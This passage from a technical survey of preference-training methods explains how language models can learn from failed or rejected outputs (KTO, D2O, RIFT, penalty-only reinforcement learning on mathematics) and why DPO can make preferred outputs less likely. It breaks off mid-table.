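KTO needs both kinds of label, but in almost any ratio. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for an imbalance, and the researchers advise giving the accepted outputs 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the failed ones. With ten failures for every accepted output, λ₋ would be 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest more weight on the failures may work better. When they discarded 90% of the accepted outputs, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

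In another test, a model trained with KTO on only one output from each UltraFeedback pair solved 50.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 40.0% for a model trained with DPO on both outputs. On a different dataset, a model trained with KTO on one output per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons against the dataset's own answers, and a model trained with DPO won 60.0%, a difference within the margin of error. In all these tests, the researchers counted every preferred output as good and every rejected one as bad. They call this assumption naive, and actual judgments of individual outputs would suit KTO better.

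### Distributional dispreference optimization

DPO without a preferred output leaves an empty place in the loss. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, fill it with the model's own writing. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), sets one human-labelled harmful answer y⁻ against K answers y₁, …, y_K that the model wrote to the same prompt:

L = −log σ( (β/K) Σ log[π(yᵢ|x)/π₀(yᵢ|x)] − α log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

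α is the weight on the harmful answer, and K was 11 in the main experiments. The loss levels off as in DPO, and the self-written answers keep the policy close to what it could already do. Nobody checks these answers, but averaging limits the damage because one bad answer among eleven receives only an eleventh of the upward push.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts. A separate reward model scored how harmful the trained model's answers were, with lower scores being better.

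| Training | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Reversed training on harmful answers | 1.21 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 |
| D2O without self-written answers | −0.91 |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 |
| D2O | −4.27 |

The variant without self-written answers uses essentially the same loss as negative preference optimization. It avoids the uselessness of reversed training but achieves much less than the full method. The instructions to answer ethically, which the researchers gave the model when sampling the anchors, matter even more. Without them, nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

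Cheng cites D2O and negative preference optimization as cases where specifying what to avoid is enough. The human labels in D2O did specify only what to avoid, but the instructions supplied a good deal of information about what to write, and negative preference optimization worked best when it also had text to preserve. Both results fit Cheng's view that a model's prior supplies much of the information about what to write. They also suggest that a developer may have to provide instructions or text to preserve for the model to make good use of that prior.

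D2O used eleven answers per prompt, which added about 154,000 outputs, and the helpfulness score fell from −11.86 to −13.17. The method also depends on a model that can write acceptable answers when asked to.

### Reward-informed fine-tuning

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest of these losses, which needs no reference model. Reward-informed fine-tuning gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of −0.2. For a correct answer, the loss is −log π(y|x), as in ordinary training, so the policy learns to imitate it. For a wrong answer, the loss is 0.2 π(y|x), which stays between 0 and 0.2 because π(y|x) is a probability.

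The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to generate eight solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and about a third of the solutions were wrong. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.0% with RIFT, 35.8% with KTO, 31.0% with DPO and 25.6% with training on the correct solutions alone. RIFT used 20.1 GB of peak memory and KTO used 42.9 GB, mainly because RIFT does not load a reference model.

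It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from the wrong answers. The penalty's gradient is proportional to π(y|x), the probability of the whole solution, which is tiny. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the solution has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the formula as written hardly penalises it. The penalty would have a real effect only if the training code applied it to each token separately. In repeated runs, quadrupling the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 only changed the average accuracy from 37.5% to 37.2%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it would also be expected if the penalty did very little.

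The comparison with training on correct solutions alone has another problem, because that training used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's. However, RIFT's advantage was largest where the most problems had both right and wrong solutions, which suggests that the failures helped. Running RIFT with the penalty set to zero and everything else unchanged would test this directly, and a developer could do so with little compute before adopting the method.

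### Choosing a method for the data at hand

| Method | Labels | Other requirements | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMPO | Accepted, failed or both | Reference model and an estimate of its failure rate | KL penalty, for failures |
| KTO | Both, in almost any ratio | Reference model | Loss that levels off, and accepted outputs |
| D2O | Failed only | Reference model and about ten self-written answers per prompt | Loss that levels off, and self-written answers |
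| RIFT | Both | None | Small bounded penalty, and accepted outputs |

KTO is the natural choice for thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from users, since these labels are noisy and often unbalanced. RIFT is worth trying when a verifier supplies both positive and negative labels and memory is limited. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO on clean preference pairs, but favour KTO when the pairs are noisy or contradict one another.

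When only failures are available, the choice of method depends on where they came from. PMPO suits failures generated by the reference model, on prompts where that model also succeeds fairly often. If the model fails 99% of the time, removing the failures leaves a target built from the remaining 1%, and the policy has seen few examples of those successes. D2O suits harmful answers collected from elsewhere, as long as the model can write better ones when instructed.

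Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, KTO can make accepted outputs less likely along with failed ones, even though its penalty on failures is bounded. Developers should therefore track the probabilities of accepted and failed outputs separately during training.

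## Training only against wrong answers

The methods in the last section combined failures with something else, such as accepted outputs, self-written answers or a KL penalty, so their results do not show what a model can learn from failures alone. Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test because researchers can train a model only on answers that a verifier marks wrong, though these can include correct answers rejected for their formatting.

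### Splitting the training signal

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a right answer typically gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two signals. Positive sample reinforcement trains only on right answers, raising their probability, while negative sample reinforcement trains only on wrong answers, lowering theirs.

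On paper, the two objectives are equivalent. Rewards alone maximise P(right), and penalties alone maximise −P(wrong). Every answer is either right or wrong, so

−P(wrong) = P(right) − 1.

Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the direction of training. If a developer could average over every possible answer, training with only rewards or only penalties would produce the same model.

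Penalizing only wrong answers and rewarding only correct ones have different effects because training uses only a few sampled answers to each problem. Suppose a model always solves a problem, half the time with algebra and half the time with a diagram. Penalties alone leave it unchanged, because no sample is wrong. Rewards alone make the model more likely to repeat whichever method it happened to use, so if it happens to use one method more often early in training, it can largely stop using the other.

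Penalizing fresh samples is also safer than the reversed training in the last section, which used a fixed set of bad outputs. Here the model writes new answers in every round, so it isn't penalized further for an answer it has stopped giving. Within a round, a clipping rule stops the training from pushing a token's probability down further once it has fallen by 20%. The training uses the model's own mistakes, whereas Di and colleagues used failures specially written to be plausible.

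### Pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt does not show how many problems a model can solve at all. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers to each problem, count the c right ones, and average

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the problem contributes 25% to Pass@1 and 79% to Pass@4.

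A large k makes rare successes count for more. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time scores 1% on Pass@1 but 92% on Pass@256. A large k also rewards lucky guesses, because the verifier checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

### Results with two Qwen models

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight sampled answers per problem. They used no KL penalty when training on rewards alone or penalties alone. They also ran GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, for comparison. The table gives Pass@k in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and two competitions.

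| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Penalties alone | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Rewards alone | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
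| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers matched or beat the starting model at every k. On MATH, it raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. Training only with rewards for right answers also raised Pass@1, but from k = 4 upwards the model solved fewer MATH problems than before training. Rewards alone also sharply reduced the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, while penalties alone kept entropy close to its original level.

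The differences at k = 256 are less certain than those at k = 1. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the scores of 46.7%, 53.3% and 43.3% correspond to 14, 16 and 13 problems.

Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode switched off to see whether training would bring out the ability anyway. On MATH, the untrained model in thinking mode had a Pass@1 of 94.5% and a Pass@64 of 97.8%. With thinking mode off, the model reached 94.0% and 98.0% after training with penalties alone, and 93.9% and 98.2% after GRPO. The paper reports the results for rewards alone only as plotted curves, which show no improvement over the untrained model and a marked decline on MATH and AMC23. Penalties were therefore enough to bring out an ability that Qwen3-4B already had, which is easier than teaching it a new one.

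### How a penalty moves probability

A language model gives each possible next token v a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities:

π_v = e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model picks token y in a wrong answer, training lowers π_y. Differentiating π_y with respect to the scores gives the direction of the update:

- the score of y changes by −π_y(1 − π_y);
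- the score of every other token v changes by +π_y π_v.

Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and three alternatives have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A step of size one has the following effect.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.054 |

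Most of the probability that A loses goes to B, the alternative the model already favoured. B had 60% of the probability outside A but receives 74% of what A loses. The penalty therefore helps a good deal if B is the right token but barely helps if D is, in which case B and C will probably have to fail too. Penalising each wrong token once would raise the right token's score by 0.21 if that token is B, and by 0.0475 if it is D. The method therefore depends on the model's prior being good.

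The formula also protects much of what the model has learned. A wrong solution contains plenty of correct grammar and arithmetic, and the penalty applies to all of it. But a token with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.0099 from its score, compared with 0.25 for a token at 0.5. The protection is weaker where the model was uncertain, and a correct step with a probability of 0.5 loses as much as a mistake with the same probability.

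### A less favourable result

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (December 2025) repeated the comparison on three models with another set of mathematics problems in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They concluded that training on only one kind of answer harms reasoning and that the earlier finding holds only for certain models.

| Model | Rewards alone | Penalties alone |
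|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Began guessing answers without reasoning | No steady progress, and some garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the only model both studies tested, and their results on it nearly agree. Tang and colleagues found that penalties alone gave about the same Pass@32 as DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both rewards and penalties. Zhu and colleagues had found that penalties alone beat GRPO by less than 2 points on each test at k = 32. The lead on the two competitions grew to 3.3 and 2.5 points at k = 256, which Tang and colleagues did not measure.

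Training length may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Zhu and colleagues warned that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of updates with penalties alone. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and divided each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 32. If each step covered one batch, they made 4,800 updates. They also found that penalties widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the training software and by the software that generates the answers. This mismatch can make long runs unstable.

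Training length matters even when training uses both signals. In an experiment in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised Pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training length cannot fully explain the dispute, however, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the same schedule that damaged the distilled model.

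### When the model rarely succeeds

An earlier study, *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), best explains why models differ. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and on logic puzzles that were very hard for both models. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the SynLogic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | Penalties alone | Rewards alone | Both |
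|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Penalties alone worked nearly as well as full training for Qwen on mathematics, but they taught neither model anything about the puzzles. The equivalence between the two objectives suggests why they failed on the puzzles. If every answer a model might give is wrong, P(wrong) is 1 whatever the policy does, so the penalties cancel out on average and add only noise. A rare right answer, in contrast, gives the model something specific to imitate.

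The noise may also do harm. According to *R³L* (2026), when failures dominate a batch, the probability taken from them spreads over other tokens and the model can unlearn structured behaviour. A similar effect may have produced the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base.

Wu and colleagues class Llama as poorly suited to mathematics, yet penalizing its wrong answers alone raised its score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for full training. This exception makes more sense if the benefit of penalties depends on how often a model already succeeds, since Llama solved about a third of the problems before training.

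Their puzzle experiment also differed slightly from that of Zhu and colleagues, who penalised every wrong answer. The puzzle experiment appears to have kept DAPO's practice of scoring answers relative to others for the same problem, which gives no penalty when all of them are wrong. If the cancellation argument is right, the missing penalties would have made little difference, but nobody seems to have checked.

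Qwen's gains are harder to interpret because its MATH500 score also rose, from 40.8% to 57.5%, when Wu and colleagues assigned rewards at random. Penalizing real mistakes instead raised it to 68.7%, so only about 11 of the 28 points gained clearly depend on which answers were marked wrong. Qwen may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Random rewards lowered Llama's score to 26.8%, so its smaller gain from penalties is better evidence that it learned from the failures.

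### Adding some reward

None of the 2026 studies considered here reran both experiments with the same models, data and training length, so the dispute remains partly open. Most of the recent work combines penalties with rewards, and the results favour giving penalties more weight than rewards. Even Tang and colleagues, who criticised using penalties alone, got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when rewards had half the weight of penalties. They also tested the mixture that Zhu and colleagues had proposed, and its average score was about a point higher than DAPO's on all three models.

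*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied the balance between reward and penalty more finely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When half the answers to a problem were right, the best setting gave each right answer +0.45 and each wrong one −1.45. A setting closer to penalties alone, +0.20 and −1.20, lowered Pass@1 on all five tests by 0.7 to 2.5 points and left Pass@256 almost unchanged. Some reward for right answers therefore makes the model give its best answer more often. That reward did not prevent a decline after hundreds of updates without a KL penalty, although Zhu and colleagues saw no such decline with their own mixture. Every method tested also stalled when Llama started with almost no success on AIME 2025.

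Like methods that use step labels, *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to spare the sound parts of a wrong answer, but it does so without labels. It reduces the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resemble those in right answers. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 57.0% accuracy with this method, 52.1% with the mixture of Zhu and colleagues, and 53.1% with GRPO. The gains over the mixture were smaller for models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, at 1.1 and 2.8 points. The method also adjusts rewards for length, so the selective penalties may not account for all of the difference.

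Penalties can also serve as a short warm-up, as Zhu and colleagues had suggested. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, began with penalties alone and then switched to GRPO. After 20 steps of penalties, Qwen3-4B wrote more than six times as many passages of reflection as before, and it reached 86% accuracy in a third of the steps that standard training needed. When training continued with penalties alone, its answers grew longer until training stalled. With the switch to GRPO, it averaged 57.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for GRPO throughout. The warm-up also left the question out of each update, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalties.

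### From right answers to human preferences

Cheng treats the result of Zhu and colleagues as evidence that alignment research should concentrate on what people reject. Part of the method does apply to other faults, because a penalty affects token scores in the same way whatever the reason for it. A developer could therefore penalise fabricated citations or broken formatting as well as wrong sums, but would need a reliable check for the fault and a model that already avoids it fairly often.

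Most preferences cannot be checked this way. A reward model's score has no natural zero, and training algorithms often subtract the batch average from it, so an output that scores 6 receives +1 in a batch that averages 5 and −1 in a batch that averages 7. Zhu and colleagues point out that this prevents a clean split into positive and negative samples. A developer who trained only on the negative signals would penalise rejected outputs instead of failed ones, and many rejected outputs are acceptable.

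Acceptable answers to an open-ended request also differ in quality, and penalizing failures doesn't teach a model which ones are better. Suppose 10% of a model's condolence letters are unacceptable, 80% are adequate and 10% are excellent. If training eliminates the unacceptable letters and the other two shares grow in proportion, only about 11% of the letters will be excellent, and there will be no failures left to learn from. Cheng would therefore use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and keep comparisons for other qualities.

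Diversity is more useful when a verifier can check the answers. A developer can then sample 256 solutions and pick out a right one, so a high Pass@256 is useful in itself. Someone who asks for a letter, by contrast, reads one or two drafts, and no program can reliably find the best of 256. Variety may still be welcome in creative work, but the developer has to reward it separately. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does so by combining comparisons between responses with a reward for differences in meaning within each group of responses.

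Finally, the method requires judging every new answer. Zhu and colleagues used batches of 1,024 problems with eight answers each, so each batch needed 8,192 judgments. A program can make these at almost no cost, but people cannot, so for most preferences an AI judge or a reward model would have to make them instead. Its mistakes would affect the training, and because the method only penalizes answers, no reward for good ones would offset a wrong rejection.

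## When training against rejected outputs backfires

Pairing every rejected output with a preferred one gives the model a target, but training can still make the preferred output less likely. Suppose DPO training lowers the preferred output's probability from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one's from 0.10 to 0.005. The preferred output goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to 20 times as likely, so with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. Together, the two outputs lose 0.195 of probability, which moves to outputs that nobody judged.

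Training against rejected outputs can make the preferred outputs less likely even as the training loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### The gradient imbalance

The DPO loss depends on the logarithms of the two probabilities, and a logarithm is steepest near zero. If the preferred output has a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.01, the gradients with respect to these probabilities are proportional in size to 1/0.20 = 5 and 1/0.01 = 100. The loss is therefore 20 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected probability as to the same change in the preferred one. Lowering the rejected probability from 0.01 to 0.005 improves the loss as much as raising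 the preferred probability from 0.20 to 0.40. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that training can push the loss towards its minimum just by driving the rejected probability to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the preferred one.

This imbalance doesn't by itself explain why the preferred output becomes less likely. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradients with respect to the log-probabilities are equal in size, and that imbalance and displacement are separate problems. If training could adjust a separate score for each output, it would raise the preferred output's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the preferred output would always become more likely. For example, if their probabilities started at 0.20 and 0.10, they would be 0.46 and 0.023 by the time the preferred output was 20 times as likely as the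 rejected one.

### Outputs that share parameters

A language model has no separate score for each output. The same parameters produce all of them, so a change that makes one output less likely can do the same to another. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. After a small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

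Δ log π(y⁺|x) = C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

Δ log π(y⁻|x) = C(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²),

where C is a positive number. The product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the same parameter changes raise both outputs. If it exceeds ‖g⁺‖², the preferred output becomes less likely.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g⁺ = (1, 0), g⁻ = (2, 1) and C = 0.1. The inner product is 2, ‖g⁺‖² is 1 and ‖g⁻‖² is 5. The preferred output's log-probability falls by 0.1 and the rejected one's by 0.3, so the gap widens by 0.2 while both outputs become less likely. If the preferred output has the larger gradient, both can become more likely instead, which is a problem when the aim is to stop the model from producing the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues showed that the inner product tends to grow as the two outputs share more tokens. They also found that the rejected output often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely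 that both probabilities fall.

Another mechanism, the squeezing effect, concentrates probability on whatever is already most likely. Suppose the next token has three main candidates with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the rejected output contains a fourth with a probability of 0.01%. Lowering that token's log-probability raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their own probabilities, as in the last section. After a step of size one, the three main candidates have probabilities of 80%, 14% and 6%. The rejected token's probability was already close to zero, so, as *SPS* (2026) explains, the main effect is to make nearly every token except the most likely one less probable.

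In DPO, the preferred output's update cancels this effect on the other tokens' scores where the two outputs share the same preceding text, but not after they diverge. The push on the rejected output also fades slowly. With β = 0.1, the push still has 40% of its initial strength when the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities has grown by 14.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues showed displacement in about the simplest case. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first trained the model to imitate the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts. The second probability is the lowest reached during training.

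| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
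| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to harmless variants, such as lowercase "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Researchers had attributed displacement to long outputs, large datasets or models with too little capacity, but here it occurred with one prompt and one-token answers.

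This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list. A token's score is the dot product of the two lists. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of every token whose list points in that direction.

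Suppose the lists have two entries, for negativity and for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from both emphasis and negativity. A step of size one in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. If their probabilities were 70%, 10% and 20%, they become 55%, 2% and 43%. "No" is now 24 times as likely as "Never", up from 7 times, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

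### A score for similar pairs

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let a be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred output, and let b be the same sum for the rejected output. The score is

CHES = a·b − ‖a‖².

The score is a·b − a·a, where a represents the preferred output's embeddings and b the rejected output's. It has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. If a is (2, 1), a rejected output with b = (3, 1) scores 7 − 5 = 2, and one with b = (1, −1) scores 1 − 5 = −4. DPO is more likely to lower the preferred output's probability on the first pair. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the dataset, without any training.

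To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained models on separate subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred outputs' log-probabilities always fell further in subsets with higher scores, and they rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the outputs and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

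### Safety training that reduced refusals

In the paper's most serious example, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

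| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts. Rates on the held-out test prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often makes models refuse more and help somewhat less, but no pair in this dataset favoured complying over refusing.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email. One answer is "I can't help with that", and the other also refuses but explains how to report phishing. The reward model scores the second higher, so the first becomes the rejected output, even though it is acceptable. DPO then makes the first answer less likely. Because the model represents the two refusals similarly, this also lowers the probability of the second answer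 and of other refusals, and the probability of answers that comply rises.

Choosing at random between two answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers. In the compliant pairs, even the preferred answer was a failed output.

### Filtering the pairs

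Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length because the original score tends to be higher when the rejected output is longer. This raised the refusal rate above its starting point instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more than that, the refusal rate fell again. Second, they added a supervised term to the loss, which also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Third, they used human-labelled answers from a wider range of models. The preferred outputs then became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop.

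Most high-scoring pairs contained either two refusals or two answers that complied. The judge had already labelled every answer, so a developer with those labels could drop these pairs without calculating scores. The score is more useful when outputs are unlabelled.

Filtering discards 85% to 95% of the data, probably including many near misses, which are the most informative failures. An output that differs from a good one in a single respect is likely to have a similar embedding. Displacement may explain why training failed so badly in the earlier experiment, where the rejected outputs were copies of good responses with two tokens swapped. Such pairs can still contain useful information that DPO extracts poorly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes keeping ambiguous pairs as comparison signals about the underlying objective, without fitting the usual loss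 to them directly. A developer could also use near misses to train a reward model, because reinforcement learning would then sample and score any output that became more common.

### Adding a supervised term or bounding the rejected one

The supervised term, −α log π(y⁺|x), rewards the model for making the preferred output more likely. Its weight α is hard to set. Cho and colleagues calculate that the DPO loss pushes up the preferred output's likelihood with a strength of at most β, while the supervised term pushes with a constant strength of α. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term is at least ten times as strong, and its share grows as the DPO part fades. In their analysis of a single pair, an α of 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, and an α of 10 moved the model far from the reference model.

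DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred output's probability falls below its original value. The penalty stops the fall but does little to raise the probability above that value.

Their own method, bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the rejected output's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λ π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) π₀(y⁻|x).

With λ = 0.5, the mixture for a rejected output that started at 0.10 never falls below 0.05, however unlikely the output becomes. In the example at the start of this section, the mixture falls only from 0.10 to 0.0525. The preferred output's probability divided by the mixture falls from 2 to 1.9, so the loss now gets slightly worse. Cho and colleagues proved that, for a single pair, the preferred output keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability (half in this case) as long as every step lowers the loss.

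The table gives their scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on the GSM8K mathematics questions.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO came first each time, but by a point or less over the next best method, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

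### Charging for probability that moves elsewhere

Two later analyses trace displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. The penalty sums π₀ × t log t over all outputs, where t is an output's new probability π divided by its original probability π₀. Because t log t is lowest at t = 0.37, an output lowers the penalty most when it falls to 37% of its original probability. This does no harm when the sum covers every output, because the penalty then also counts the outputs that must rise in return. But DPO computes its loss from only two outputs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem whose penalty covers only the judged outputs. If some unjudged output has a reward at least as high as theirs, the best solution to that problem cuts every judged output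 to 37% of its original probability or less.

SquaredPO replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method to summarise Reddit posts, then compared its summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training but hardly improved on the original model. It still made the preferred outputs less likely, though by less than DPO did. The researchers proved that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

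In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) bring the missing outputs back into the loss by treating all unjudged outputs as one extra output. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the judged outputs. For preference pairs, they add a tie between this extra output and each judged output. In the opening example, the extra output's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.895 while the preferred output's probability halves. The loss term for a tie is lowest when both probabilities change by the same factor, so this shift now increases the loss. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities DPO already uses.

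When a 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate fell, while the new method's length and win rate stayed steady. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with the best β for each method, the new method scored 29.0 on IFEval to DPO's 19.2, and 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 to DPO's 18.4%.

### Easing off when the rejected output is already unlikely

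*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) addresses the squeezing effect by weakening the push on rejected outputs that have already become improbable. Its method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected output's term by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the average probability of the output's tokens. At the standard settings, the multiplier falls from 0.99 at an average of 0.2 to 0.5 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.05.

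The table shows how several remedies changed log-probabilities in a 410-million-parameter model trained on pairs from HH-RLHF, relative to the model before preference training. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the two outputs instead of an ever wider one, Cal-DPO pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred outputs | Unrelated outputs |
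|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extra supervised training, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
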